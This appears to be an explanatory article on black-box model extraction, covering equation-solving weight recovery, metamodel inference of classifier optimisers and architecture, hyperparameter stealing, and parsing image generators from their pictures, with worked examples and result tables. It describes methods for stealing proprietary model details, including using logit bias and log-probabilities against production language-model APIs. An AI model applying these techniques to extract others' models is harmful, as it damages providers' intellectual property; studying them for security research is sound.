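# What black-box model extraction reveals about how released generative models were trained

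## Training recipes, black-box access and model extraction

Model extraction, also called model stealing, is the recovery of a machine-learning model's behaviour, weights or design from its outputs. People who attempt it have black-box access, which means they can send inputs to the model and see its outputs but not its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Computer-security researchers study extraction mainly as a threat to companies that sell access to models. The same methods also let outsiders learn something about how a company built a model when the company does not disclose it.

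Many companies withhold details of how they trained their models. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on the model left out its size and architecture, the hardware, the amount of computation, the construction of the dataset and the training method. Google likewise withheld the size and architecture of PaLM 2. Both companies still offered access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which takes a prompt from a customer's program and returns the model's answer.

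### The parts of a training recipe

A training recipe is the set of choices that produce a model, including its architecture. Most language models are stacks of transformer layers, in which the representation of each word can draw on the words before it. The number of layers is the model's depth. Its hidden width, also called the hidden dimension or embedding size, is the length of the vector (the list of numbers) from which the model computes its output. The parameter count is roughly the total number of weights. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* that these figures determine a model's running cost, memory use and capability, and that providers commonly keep them secret. Two models with the same parameter count can need very different amounts of computation, because a dense model uses all its parameters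 for every piece of text, while a mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks and sends each piece through only a few of them.

Pretraining data is the large body of text or images from which the model first learns. Developers' choices about this data include which sources to use, in what proportions, and how to filter them.

Optimisation is the search for good weights. De Cristofaro (2020), in *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning*, describes the standard procedure, stochastic gradient descent, in which the training program repeatedly picks an example or a small batch, computes the model's prediction and its loss (a number that measures the error), and shifts the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. The developer chooses the optimiser, which is the rule for updating the weights from the gradient of the loss; the learning rate, which scales each update; the batch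 size; the schedule for changing the learning rate during training; and any regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights that keeps the model from fitting its training examples too closely.

Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, such as written examples of good answers or human ratings of the model's own answers. It turns a general text predictor into an assistant with a particular tone that refuses certain requests. Hyperparameters are settings that the developer chooses and the model does not learn, such as the number of layers and the learning rate.

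Sampling settings control how a trained model produces its answers. They are not part of the training recipe, since the provider or the customer can change them without changing the model's weights. The same is true of the effort setting in reasoning models, which controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before it responds, as OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* explains. The answers reflect both training and deployment, so an outsider who sees only the answers has to separate the two effects.

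### From prompt to token

Suppose a user sends the words "The capital of France is". A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with a number. According to Carlini and colleagues, Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and GPT-4 has one of about 100,000. The model's layers then transform these numbers step by step, producing a hidden vector of length h at the end of the prompt. Across the LLaMA models, h ranges from 4,096 to 8,192.

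A last matrix W, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, turns the hidden vector g(p) of prompt p into logits, the raw scores of all possible next tokens:

z = W · g(p)

The vocabulary is much larger than h, so the logits have less freedom to vary than their number suggests, and this is the property from which attackers measured the hidden width of OpenAI's models in 2024. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

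pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / τ)

Here τ is the temperature. At τ = 1 the formula gives the model's own distribution. A higher temperature flattens that distribution, and a lower one concentrates it on the most likely tokens. The system then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A log-probability is the logarithm of a token's probability, and some APIs return it alongside the text. A logit bias is a number the user adds to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. A toy vocabulary of three tokens shows the effect of each setting.

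| Token | Logit | Probability at τ = 1 | Log-probability at τ = 1 | Probability at τ = 2 | Probability at τ = 1 with a bias of +1 on "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 0.67 | −0.41 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Lyon | 1 | 0.24 | −1.41 | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| the | 0 | 0.09 | −2.41 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Each token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by all tokens, so an API that returned every log-probability would reveal everything about the logits except that constant. The bias column matters because the option, which customers use to ban or favour words, also lets an attacker push an unlikely token into the part of the distribution that the API returns.

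How much a provider reveals varies from step to step. The customer usually learns how many tokens the prompt contained. Providers withhold the hidden vector and the full logits; Carlini and colleagues knew of no production model whose API returned full logits. Providers differ most over log-probabilities. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create chat completion*, lists a temperature from 0 to 2, a logit bias from −100 to 100 and log-probabilities for up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, though support depends on the model. The customer always receives the text and can also measure how long the answer took, which the response itself doesn't report.

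An image generator returns a picture and has no list of candidate tokens and probabilities for an API to include with it. In a generative adversarial network, the network that makes the picture is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish generated samples from real ones. A diffusion model makes the picture by starting from random noise and removing it in steps.

### Downloadable weights and query-only models

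All of this concerns models that outsiders can only query. When a developer releases the weights for download, anyone can read the depth, width and parameter count from the files and inspect the logits and hidden vectors. Security researchers call this white-box access. The training data and optimisation settings may still be missing, because weight files need not contain them. Since the design of a downloadable model is public, researchers can test an extraction method on it and check the answer before trying the method on a model whose design is secret.

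### The first equation-solving attacks

The modern study of extraction began with *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Lowd and Meek had described a way to steal the weights of a simple yes-or-no classifier in 2005, but it took at least 11 queries per weight, according to the survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023). The 2016 attack needed about one query per weight. By then, Amazon, Google and others had begun to sell predictions by the query, and most of these services returned a precise confidence value with each answer.

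Take logistic regression, a model that estimates the probability of a "yes" from d input features. It has d weights w and one bias β, and its output is

f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + β)))

An attacker who sees f(x) can invert the logistic function, because ln(f(x) / (1 − f(x))) = w · x + β. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and β, and d + 1 independent queries are enough to solve for them. With two features, the input (0, 0) gives β, (1, 0) gives the first weight plus β, and (0, 1) gives the second weight plus β, so three queries recover the whole model.

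In experiments by Tramèr and colleagues, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies agreed with their targets on every input tested, and the attack cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time. A small neural network with 2,225 weights took more work because its equations have no direct solution. The group fitted a copy to 11,125 of the network's outputs, and the two models then agreed on more than 99.9% of test inputs. They also attacked the live services of Amazon and BigML, targeting models they had trained in their own accounts.

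None of this carries over to a modern language model as a whole. Carlini and colleagues list four obstacles to applying even the later, more powerful attacks that recover whole neural networks. Language models take discrete tokens as inputs, so an attacker cannot change an input by a tiny amount and measure how the output changes. They also contain components that the methods cannot handle, and they are orders of magnitude larger than any network stolen that way. Finally, their APIs return numbers of limited precision.

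### Copying behaviour, recovering weights, inferring attributes

People most often extract a model to copy its behaviour. The attacker collects the target's answers to many inputs and trains a substitute on the pairs. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) gathers 97 papers on stealing model behaviour, 47 of which attack image classifiers this way. It distinguishes two measures of success. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy gives the right answer, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, even when the target is wrong.

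A more ambitious attack recovers the model's weights, as in the logistic-regression case. An attacker who has the weights can also reproduce the model's behaviour exactly.

Attribute inference recovers a property of a model, such as its depth, its optimiser, its batch size or the presence of a certain source in its training data, without producing a copy of the model. The estimates are often rough for large models, but even a rough estimate can be useful.

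The literature uses "model extraction" and related terms inconsistently. De Cristofaro reserves "model extraction" for obtaining an equivalent or near-equivalent model and calls imitation from input-output pairs "functionality stealing". *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) classes the recovery of weights and architecture as functionality extraction, whereas *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) distinguishes architecture stealing from functionality stealing. A claim that someone has "extracted" a model can therefore mean that they recovered anything from a single number to a working replica.

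### Why a good copy can leave the recipe unknown

Even a faithful copy of a model does not establish how the original was trained. One clear reason is that the copy has its own training recipe. *JudgeStealer* (2026) describes an earlier attack, Model Leeching, that trained a compact model such as RoBERTa-Large on answers from ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo until it matched the larger model on a chosen task. The copy has RoBERTa's layers, so inspecting them would reveal nothing about ChatGPT's architecture. Many of the substitutes for image classifiers in the 2025 review by Oliynyk and colleagues also differ in architecture from their targets.

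Even an attacker who recovers a model's exact weights learns little about how it was trained. Tramèr and colleagues point out that the effort needed to extract a logistic regression does not depend on the size of the training set. The attacker gets d + 1 numbers whether the owner used a thousand records or a million, and cannot tell from them which it was. Kernel logistic regression is an exception because it stores some of its training points inside the model. When the group extracted such a model of handwritten digits, they also obtained recognisable training images. Wang and Gong, whose method Oliynyk and colleagues summarise in their 2023 survey, recovered the strength of regularisation from known weights. Training stops where the slope of the loss and the slope of the penalty, multiplied by the regularisation strength, sum to zero, so an attacker can solve for that strength. But the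 attacker must have the weights first, and the loss also depends on the training data.

More fundamentally, different training recipes can produce the same outputs. Multiclass logistic regression with a regularisation penalty has a single best solution. Any optimiser that runs to convergence reaches it, at any workable learning rate and batch size, so the trained model holds no trace of these choices. By contrast, a neural network's loss has many local minima, and the optimiser's path can influence where training stops. Researchers use this for attribute inference by training reference models with known settings and looking for differences in their outputs.

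Queries can similarly fail to reveal a model's architecture. A kernel model with extra stored points of weight zero computes exactly the same function as the smaller model without them. In a language model, multiplying W by an invertible matrix and applying the inverse to the hidden vector leaves every logit unchanged. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for the usual kind of transformer, no attacker can recover W exactly, even from complete logits. Deployment settings add further ambiguity, because a model sampled at temperature 2 has the same output probabilities as a model with logits half as large sampled at temperature 1.

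These are cases of exact equality. Near-equality is much easier to find, because an attacker compares models on a finite number of inputs, and two networks of different depth may agree on all of them.

### Query budget, output resolution and access limits

How much an attacker can learn depends on both the model and the conditions of access. One of these conditions is the query budget, which covers how many queries or tokens the attacker can send and at what price. In 2016 Google charged at least $0.50 per 1,000 queries, so ten dollars bought at most 20,000. Carlini's group distinguish an attack's token cost, which determines the bill, from its query cost, which determines how long the attack takes under a rate limit. An attack can use fewer tokens by making more queries, or fewer queries by using more tokens.

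Output resolution is the amount of detail in each answer. A classifier shown a photograph might return only "cat", or "cat 0.83, fox 0.12, dog 0.05". In order of increasing detail, a language model might return only text, one log-probability per token, a short list of log-probabilities per token, or the full set of logits. When Tramèr and colleagues used only labels, without confidence values, their attacks still succeeded against several types of model but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

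Access limits are whatever the provider forbids or hides, such as API options, request rates, timing and accounts. In July 2025 Microsoft listed temperature, log-probabilities and logit bias among the parameters that reasoning models on its Azure service did not support. According to Ellis and colleagues, most commercial providers now show only the log-probability of the chosen token and no longer allow a logit bias. One user reports the same behaviour for the GPT-5.4 series in an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, but this is not an official statement. Some limits concern side channels, which leak information through how an answer is delivered rather than through its content. For instance, OpenAI by default pads the chunks of a streamed response with random characters so that their size reveals less.

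## Inferring a classifier's design and optimiser from its answers

The claim that hyperparameters leak through queries comes from work on classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories, rather than on models that generate text or pictures. In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), Oh, Augustin and colleagues trained thousands of small networks to recognise handwritten digits, choosing and recording the settings for each. They then trained another network to predict those settings from the classifiers' answers. This method, called kennen, identified the right optimiser about 72% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

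### Eleven thousand digit classifiers

The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection with 60,000 training images. Training a network for this task takes about five minutes on one graphics processor (GPU), which is why the group could train so many.

Every network had two to four convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, followed by two to four fully connected layers, which combine the results. The networks differed in filter size and in activation function, the non-linear step that follows each layer. Some had max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small patch, and some had dropout, which switches off random units during training. Training used one of three optimisers (plain stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, and two variants called Adam and RMSprop) and one of three batch sizes. Each network was trained on all of the training images, on one of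 two halves or on one of four quarters.

These options combine in 18,144 ways, and the group also varied the random seed. They trained 10,000 of the possible networks in 40 GPU-days and discarded those with less than 98% accuracy, which left 8,582. They then grouped networks that differed only in their seed into ensembles, which answer jointly, and this brought the total to 11,282. They used 5,000 of these as reference models and 1,000 as targets.

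Every network trained for 100 passes through its data at a learning rate of 0.1, so the experiment cannot show whether a classifier's answers reveal its learning rate or the length of its training.

### Fixed queries, optimised queries and both

In the simplest variant, kennen-o, the attacker picks 100 ordinary digit images and runs them through every reference model. The choice of images makes little difference. Each model returns ten probabilities per image, one for each digit, so 1,000 numbers represent each model. The attacker trains a second network, the metamodel, to predict all twelve attributes from these numbers, then sends the same 100 images to the target and feeds its answers to the metamodel.

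In kennen-i, the attacker designs a single image to detect a single attribute. To detect max-pooling, for example, the attacker starts from a digit and adjusts its pixels until reference models with max-pooling tend to label it "1" and those without it tend to label it "0". The attacker then uses the target's label for this image to predict whether the target has max-pooling. Adjusting the pixels requires gradients only from the reference models, which the attacker owns. The method handles only attributes with at most ten possible values, and the strange-looking image might alert the target's owner.

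The third variant, kennen-io, optimises a set of images and the metamodel together. It can predict all the attributes at once and was the most accurate variant for every attribute.

The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged so that each possible value of an attribute counts equally. The two variants that use full probabilities used 100 queries. The single-image variant received only the target's most likely digit.

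| Attribute | Guessing | Ordinary images (kennen-o) | One optimised image (kennen-i) | Optimised images (kennen-io) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | 25.0 | 80.6 | 43.5 | 88.4 |
| Dropout | 50.0 | 94.6 | 77.0 | 95.8 |
| Max-pooling | 50.0 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 99.5 |
| Filter size | 50.0 | 84.6 | 88.5 | 97.7 |
| Convolutional layers | 33.3 | 67.1 | 54.5 | 80.3 |
| Fully connected layers | 33.3 | 77.3 | 41.0 | 80.2 |
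| Parameter count (eight ranges) | 12.5 | 41.7 | 32.3 | 45.2 |
| Ensemble | 50.0 | 54.0 | 46.5 | 60.2 |
| Optimiser | 33.3 | 71.8 | 45.7 | 79.3 |
| Batch size | 33.3 | 50.4 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Amount of training data | 33.3 | 73.8 | 42.6 | 84.8 |
| Which part of the data | 14.3 | 90.0 | 29.3 | 95.6 |
| Average | 34.9 | 73.4 | 52.7 | 80.1 |

The optimiser clearly leaves a trace in these networks. Batch size is much harder to infer, and even the best variant got it wrong almost half the time. Wrong predictions tended to be neighbouring values. For instance, the metamodel confused two layers with three more often than with four, which suggests it had learned something related to depth itself.

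A metamodel could in principle infer the settings from each classifier's accuracy alone. Oh and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy varied little between attribute values. The amount of training data was a partial exception, since the median network reached 99.0% when trained on all the data and 98.5% when trained on a quarter of it. When the group plotted the networks' answers in two dimensions, those trained with RMSprop formed a visible cluster, as did those with dropout. Why an optimiser affects the answers in this way remains unexplained, and the group describe their analysis as only a glimpse of the reasons.

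### Probabilities, rankings and single labels

Oh and colleagues repeated the test with less detailed answers, again using 100 ordinary images.

| What the target returns | Average over 12 attributes | Optimiser | Batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of every digit | 73.4 | 71.8 | 50.4 |
| Digits ranked by likelihood, no numbers | 69.7 | 65.3 | 47.0 |
| Least likely digit only | 54.4 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
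| Most likely digit only | 39.5 | 36.1 | 35.3 |
| Guessing | 34.9 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

Removing the probabilities but keeping the ranking of the digits lowers the attacker's accuracy by only four points on average. Most of the loss comes from hiding everything except the top answer. All of these classifiers are at least 98% accurate, so they nearly always give the same top answer, which makes it almost useless for telling them apart. They differ more in their second choice, and revealing it brings the largest single gain in the attacker's accuracy.

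Oh and colleagues' conclusion that 100 single-label answers already reveal a great deal about a model holds for the least likely label, which an ordinary service has little reason to return. With the most likely label, the optimiser prediction is barely better than a guess. A single optimised image makes up some of the difference, raising the accuracy of the optimiser prediction to 45.7% using only the top label, but the attacker needs a separate image for each attribute.

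The method needed relatively few queries. Accuracy with ordinary images levelled off at about 500, and 100 gave most of the benefit. But adding reference models still improved the predictions at 5,000, the largest number the group tried.

### Targets unlike the reference models

In the main experiment, the targets came from the same population as the reference models. A real attacker wouldn't know whether the target resembled the references, so Oh and colleagues also withheld certain settings from the references and used them only in the targets. They measured how much of the above-chance accuracy survived:

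(accuracy on unfamiliar targets − chance) / (accuracy on familiar targets − chance)

When the reference classifiers had two or three layers of each type and the targets had four, 77% of the advantage remained for ordinary images and 81% for optimised ones. These figures fell to 64% and 70% when the references were trained with SGD or Adam in batches of 64 or 128 and the targets with RMSprop in batches of 256.

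These scores exclude the withheld attributes themselves. If no reference model used RMSprop, the metamodel cannot identify it. An attacker using those reference models might correctly infer a target's depth and activation function but still report the wrong optimiser, and nothing in the output would reveal the error.

The group also tried the method on larger classifiers trained on ImageNet, a big collection of photographs. They considered it too expensive to train thousands of these, so they used 19 networks that others had already trained. The networks belonged to five architectural families, such as VGG and ResNet, with two to five members each. In each trial, the group held out one network per family as a target and trained the metamodel on the other 14. The metamodel identified the correct family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, compared with 20% for guessing.

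This result is often useful to an attacker, because images designed to fool one network tend to fool others in its family. It is also much narrower than the digit result, because the group predicted only the family. The 19 existing networks did not vary systematically in optimiser or batch size, so a metamodel could not learn to infer either from them.

### Solving for the regularisation strength

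Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, took a different route that needs no reference models: the recovery of the regularisation strength from known weights, mentioned earlier. With that strength written as λ, training minimises

L(w) + λR(w)

where L is the loss on the training data and R is the penalty. With **b** for the gradient of the loss and **a** for the gradient of the penalty, the zero-slope condition at the minimum is

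**b** + λ**a** = 0

Anyone who knows the weights, the training data and the form of the objective can compute **a** and **b**, which leaves λ as the only unknown. A model with many weights supplies one equation per weight, usually far more than necessary, and the attacker takes the value that fits them best:

λ̂ = −(**a** · **b**) / (**a** · **a**)

Ridge regression, which fits a line with a penalty on the squared weights, shows the calculation in miniature. Suppose the owner fits y = wx to two training points, (1, 2) and (2, 5), with λ = 1. Training minimises

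(2 − w)² + (5 − 2w)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(5 + λ) = 12, so the trained weight is w = 2. An attacker who knows the two points and this weight rearranges the equation:

λ = 12/w − 5 = 12/2 − 5 = 1

The recovery is exact because the weight is exactly at the minimum. If the attacker has a weight of 2.01 instead of 2, the estimate of λ is 0.97. With 2.1, the estimate drops to 0.71, so a 5% error in the weight causes a 29% error in λ. Wang and Gong prove more generally that, for small deviations from the minimum, the error in λ grows in proportion to the deviation.

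Wrong training data can cause a larger error. If the attacker believes the second point was (2, 4), the equation becomes λ = 10/2 − 5 = 0, and the attacker concludes that the owner used no regularisation.

Wang and Gong tried values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 on six datasets. For regression models with known weights, the relative error stayed below 0.01%. The attack also worked on three-layer neural networks. Rounding the weights to one decimal place increased the errors, but they stayed below about 0.1% for lasso, a regression method that penalises the absolute size of the weights.

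An attacker who lacks the weights can recover them first. Wang and Gong tested this on Amazon Machine Learning by combining their method with the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues. They uploaded 3% of a training set of bank records and had a model trained on it, with an outside tuning service choosing λ. They then sent 200 queries to recover the weights, solved for λ and used that value to train on the full set. This cost $0.16, compared with $1.02 for tuning on all the data, and the final model's accuracy was within 1% of that of the model tuned on all the data. The experiment checked the recovered λ only indirectly, through the retrained model's accuracy, which is fairly insensitive to small errors in λ.

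Wang and Gong considered a customer who uploads data to a training service and wants to avoid paying for its tuning. This customer has the training data and usually knows the objective, but an outsider who queries a company's finished model normally has neither. *Privacy in Deep Learning* (Mireshghallah, Taram and colleagues, 2020) summarises hyperparameter stealing in one sentence, as finding settings such as the regularisation coefficient or the architecture. That sentence doesn't mention these conditions, so a reader could easily think the result is much more general than it is.

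The method also covers only settings that appear in the objective. Wang and Gong leave architecture, dropout, learning rate and batch size to future work. The attack fails if the attacker does not know which learning algorithm the owner used. That problem may have no solution, because a logistic regression and a support vector machine (also a classifier) with different regularisation strengths could end up with identical weights. Stopping training before the slope reaches zero adds further error.

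### When the training data are unknown

Kennen has a similar dependence on the training data. Its reference models and targets were all trained on MNIST. To test kennen without this shared training data, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *DREAM*, trained reference classifiers on cartoons and applied kennen to three targets with the same architecture, one trained on cartoons, one on photographs and one on sketches. Kennen's average accuracy was about 80% for the cartoon target and about 40%, close to guessing, for the other two.

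The metamodel fails because a classifier's probabilities reflect both its settings and the pictures it learned from, and a metamodel trained on one kind of picture cannot separate the two.

The group's own method, also called DREAM, tries to remove the influence of the training pictures. It uses reference models trained on several collections of pictures that share the same categories but differ in style. A network called the generator compresses each model's answers into a shorter list of features. Each collection also has a discriminator, a network that learns to recognise features from that collection. The generator learns to produce features that the discriminators can't tell apart but that a metamodel can still use to predict the attributes. Ideally, the features then depend on the attributes and not on the pictures' style.

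Li and colleagues tested this on nine attributes with 100 queries, using full probabilities. In each row of the table, the reference models were trained on the other collections of the same type, either pictures (photographs, cartoons and sketches) or handwritten digits. The kennen figures come from a version the group trained on the same mixture of reference models.

| Target's training data | Kennen, average | DREAM, average | DREAM, optimiser | DREAM, batch size |
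|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 47.5 | 52.4 | 40.5 | 47.8 |
| Cartoons | 45.9 | 48.7 | 38.3 | 45.0 |
| Sketches | 43.3 | 51.5 | 43.5 | 43.8 |
| Digits, MNIST | 50.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 | 39.0 |
| Digits, EMNIST | 50.1 | 56.9 | 47.4 | 41.0 |
| Digits, DIDA | 45.1 | 50.7 | 42.1 | 40.2 |
| Digits, USPS | 44.2 | 48.0 | 40.4 | 38.4 |
| Guessing | 39.8 | 39.8 | 33.3 | 33.3 |

DREAM beats kennen in every row, but it regains only a small part of the loss. For targets trained on cartoons, kennen scored about 80% with cartoon references, while DREAM scored 48.7% with photographs and sketches. Predictions of the optimiser were 5 to 14 points better than guessing. These gains are measurable over a thousand test models, but an attacker with one target would probably still get its optimiser wrong.

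The change of data reduces the accuracy of inference more for some attributes than for others. DREAM detected batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network, in 91% of cases for EMNIST targets but only 60% for DIDA targets.

The attacker must still know the target's categories to collect suitable pictures. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable, since a service normally tells its customers which labels it can return. A revised version of the work, *DREAM* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024), relaxed the requirement and attacked classifiers with 110 categories, only five of which the references shared. Its average accuracy was 54.6%. *DREAM* also attacked vision transformers, which apply the architecture behind most language models to patches of an image. It identified their exact number of transformer layers, which ranged from two to ten, 20% of the time, against 11% for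 guessing. It identified their optimiser 57% of the time.

In this setting, accuracy fluctuated without rising steadily as the number of reference models grew from 1,000 to 5,000, whereas kennen's accuracy had kept improving with more models when the training data matched. Adding models trained on mismatched data seems to be a poor substitute for having a few trained on matching data.

### Why large generative models are out of reach

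Li and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is the compute needed to train reference models. Training 13,000 took about 45 GPU-days at five minutes each. If each had taken one GPU-day, which is still very little for a generative model, even 5,000 would have needed nearly 14 years on one GPU. One large language model occupies a big cluster of GPUs for weeks, so it is impractical to train thousands to learn how their settings affect their answers.

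An attacker could train small models instead, but the target would then differ from every reference in size, depth and probably training data. The experiments with withheld settings and unfamiliar pictures suggest that this would reduce accuracy, but measuring the loss would require large models of known design. The attacker would also face a wider range of possible recipes than Oh and colleagues, who chose among three optimisers and three batch sizes and knew that the correct ones were always among them.

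The alternative is to use existing models, as in the ImageNet test. Researchers have since applied the same idea to the output of image generators, and others have used open-weight models to calibrate estimates of a language model's size. But developers choose many settings together, so a collection of finished models rarely contains two that differ only in their optimiser. If the models with one optimiser also tend to be larger or to share a data source, a metamodel may learn to predict the optimiser from their size or data source.

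## Inferring an image generator's design and losses from its pictures

Model parsing predicts a generator's hyperparameters from its pictures. Unlike kennen, it needs no chosen queries or probabilities. A single picture from a website is enough, even if nobody knows which program made it. *Reverse Engineering of Generative Models* (Asnani, Yin and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task and tested it on 116 generators. Its parser predicted architecture better than simple guessing rules did, but its results were much weaker for loss functions, the only part of the task that concerns training itself.

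Meta developed the method with Michigan State University and presented it in *Reverse engineering generative models from a single deepfake image* (2021) as a forensic tool for tracing deepfakes to the model behind them. An investigator could, for example, compare the predictions for two fake pictures to judge whether they came from the same unknown generator. Asnani and colleagues judged this correctly about 80% of the time. The comparison works even if the predicted hyperparameters are wrong, as long as they are wrong in the same way for both pictures.

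### The generators and their labels

The group collected 1,000 pictures from each of 116 generators. Of these, 81 were generative adversarial networks (GANs), and 13 were variational autoencoders, which learn to compress pictures and rebuild them. Another 11 were autoregressive models, which produce a picture pixel by pixel, and 5 were normalising flows, which turn noise into a picture through reversible steps. The other 6 were programs that alter an existing photograph so that a classifier mislabels it. Faces were the output of 47 generators, and the rest produced digits, objects and other scenes.

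The group gave each generator 25 labels based on its published description. Fifteen describe the architecture. Nine of these are numbers, such as the count of layers or parameters, and six are categories, such as the type of normalisation. The other ten labels record which loss function or functions the developers used in training. L1 loss, for example, measures the absolute difference between two pictures' pixels, while mean squared error (MSE) squares the differences so that large ones count more. Wasserstein and hinge losses train a GAN using the output of its second network.

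The labels do not include the optimiser, learning rate, batch size or training data, so the parser cannot predict them.

### Estimating a fingerprint

Generators leave faint, regular patterns in their pictures, somewhat as a camera's sensor does. Researchers call such a pattern a fingerprint. Asnani and colleagues trained a network that takes a picture and outputs a fingerprint F of the same size. No one knows what the correct fingerprint looks like, so the group could not train the network on examples. Instead they set four constraints based on earlier findings about fingerprints:

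- F should be faint.
- F should contain little coarse detail.
- F should contain a strong repeating pattern of fine detail.
- F should have similar patterns in the horizontal and vertical directions.

The last three use the Fourier transform, written 𝓕 here, which describes a picture as a sum of waves. Coarse detail corresponds to low frequencies and fine detail to high ones. If L and H are filters that keep only the low and the high frequencies, training minimises

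0.05‖F‖² + 0.001‖L(𝓕(F))‖² − 0.1 max H(𝓕(F)) + ‖𝓕(F) − 𝓕(F)ᵀ‖²

The terms are in the same order as the list. The third term has a minus sign because the network should make that value large. The group trained this network together with the parser, so the fingerprint also had to be useful for predicting the labels.

### From the fingerprint to the labels

Predicting each label directly worked badly, so the group first sorted the training generators into clusters with similar labels. One part of the parser predicts the typical labels of a generator's cluster, and another predicts how the generator differs from that cluster.

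For numbers, the parser adds the two predictions. If the cluster averages 30 layers and the predicted difference is 5, the estimate is 35. For categories and losses, it computes a weight p between 0 and 1 and combines the two sets of scores:

final score = p × cluster score + (1 − p) × individual score

During training, p should be 1 when the generator has the usual value for its cluster and 0 when it does not.

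### Results on held-out generators

Asnani and colleagues built four test sets of 12 generators. Each set contained six GANs and a mixture of the other types. For each test set, they trained the parser on the other 104 generators, then averaged the four results.

They compared the parser with two baselines. The first was the same parser trained with the labels shuffled among the generators. The second always predicted the average number or the most common category. They also tested the parser without its clusters and without the fingerprint constraints.

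| Method | Architecture numbers, error | Architecture categories, F1 | Architecture categories, accuracy | Losses, F1 | Losses, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 0.184 | 0.529 | 57.5% | 0.636 | 71.6% |
| Constant rule | 0.164 | 0.612 | 60.4% | 0.751 | 73.6% |
| No clusters | 0.161 | 0.607 | 59.3% | 0.687 | 63.3% |
| No fingerprint constraints | 0.170 | 0.700 | 66.3% | 0.800 | 76.3% |
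| Full parser | 0.149 | 0.718 | 70.6% | 0.813 | 79.2% |

The error column uses a separate scale for each number, with 0 as its smallest value in the collection and 1 as its largest. F1 is a score with a maximum of 1 that accounts for both false alarms and missed cases.

The parser makes a real gain on the architecture categories, where its accuracy is ten points above the constant rule's. Its numerical predictions are less impressive. The deepest generators have around 100 layers, so an error of 0.149 in depth would be about 15 layers. Asnani and colleagues suggest that practical use requires an error below 0.1 and an F1 score above 0.9, and their parser meets neither threshold.

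For losses, the parser's reported gain over the constant rule is 5.6 points of accuracy, or about half a label out of ten. Even this gain is doubtful, because the constant rule scores slightly better than the parser on the published labels. No loss appears in more than half of the 116 generators, so the rule marks every loss as unused. Only 92 of the 480 loss labels for the 48 held-out generators are "used", so the rule is right on the other 388, or 80.8%.

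It is unclear why the group report 73.6% for this rule. The same calculation for the architecture categories gives 60.8%, close to the 60.4% they report. The parser still has the better F1 score, and a rule that never identifies a loss would be useless to an investigator. But the accuracy figure is poor evidence that the parser can detect how a generator was trained.

### Hyperparameters as a graph

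Developers tend to choose certain settings together. Networks with more layers usually have more parameters, and developers who use L1 loss seldom add L2, a similar loss based on squared errors. Guo, Asnani and colleagues built these patterns into the parser in *Tracing Hyperparameter Dependencies for Model Parsing via Learnable Graph Pooling Network* (2023).

Their graph has 55 nodes. Ten represent the losses and 18 represent yes-or-no architecture features, such as whether the generator uses batch normalisation. The other 27 represent nine architecture numbers, each divided into three ranges. An arrow runs from setting i to setting j if a large enough share of the generators with i also have j. The cut-off is 45% in the final version. Suppose 10 generators use loss A, 20 use loss B and 7 use both. The graph then has an arrow from A to B, because 70% of the generators that use A also use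 B. It has no arrow from B to A, because only 35% of the generators that use B also use A.

A first network examines the picture and gives each node a list of features h. Each layer of the graph network then updates every node using its neighbours:

hᵢ(new) = ReLU(Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W hⱼ + b)

Here Aᵢⱼ shows whether nodes i and j are connected, W and b are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The network also merges related nodes, such as those for different pixel losses. It updates this smaller graph and then restores the original nodes, which lets information travel between settings that are far apart in the graph. The parser then predicts each hyperparameter from its updated nodes.

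Guo and colleagues tested the method on the original 116 generators and on a new collection of 140 that included many diffusion models.

| Collection | Method | Architecture numbers, error | Architecture categories, F1 | Losses, F1 | Losses, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 116 generators | Asnani and colleagues | 0.149 | 0.718 | 0.813 | 79.2% |
| 116 generators | Guo and colleagues | 0.130 | 0.743 | 0.841 | 83.3% |
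| 140 generators | Asnani and colleagues | 0.139 | 0.730 | 0.805 | 78.9% |
| 140 generators | Guo and colleagues | 0.120 | 0.795 | 0.846 | 83.3% |

The new method is better on every measure. On the 116 generators, it also beats the 80.8% scored by marking every loss as unused, but only by 2.5 points. The group report that maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a statistical comparison of two sets of pictures, is one of the two easiest losses to predict. But none of the held-out generators is labelled as using it, so the correct answer is always "no".

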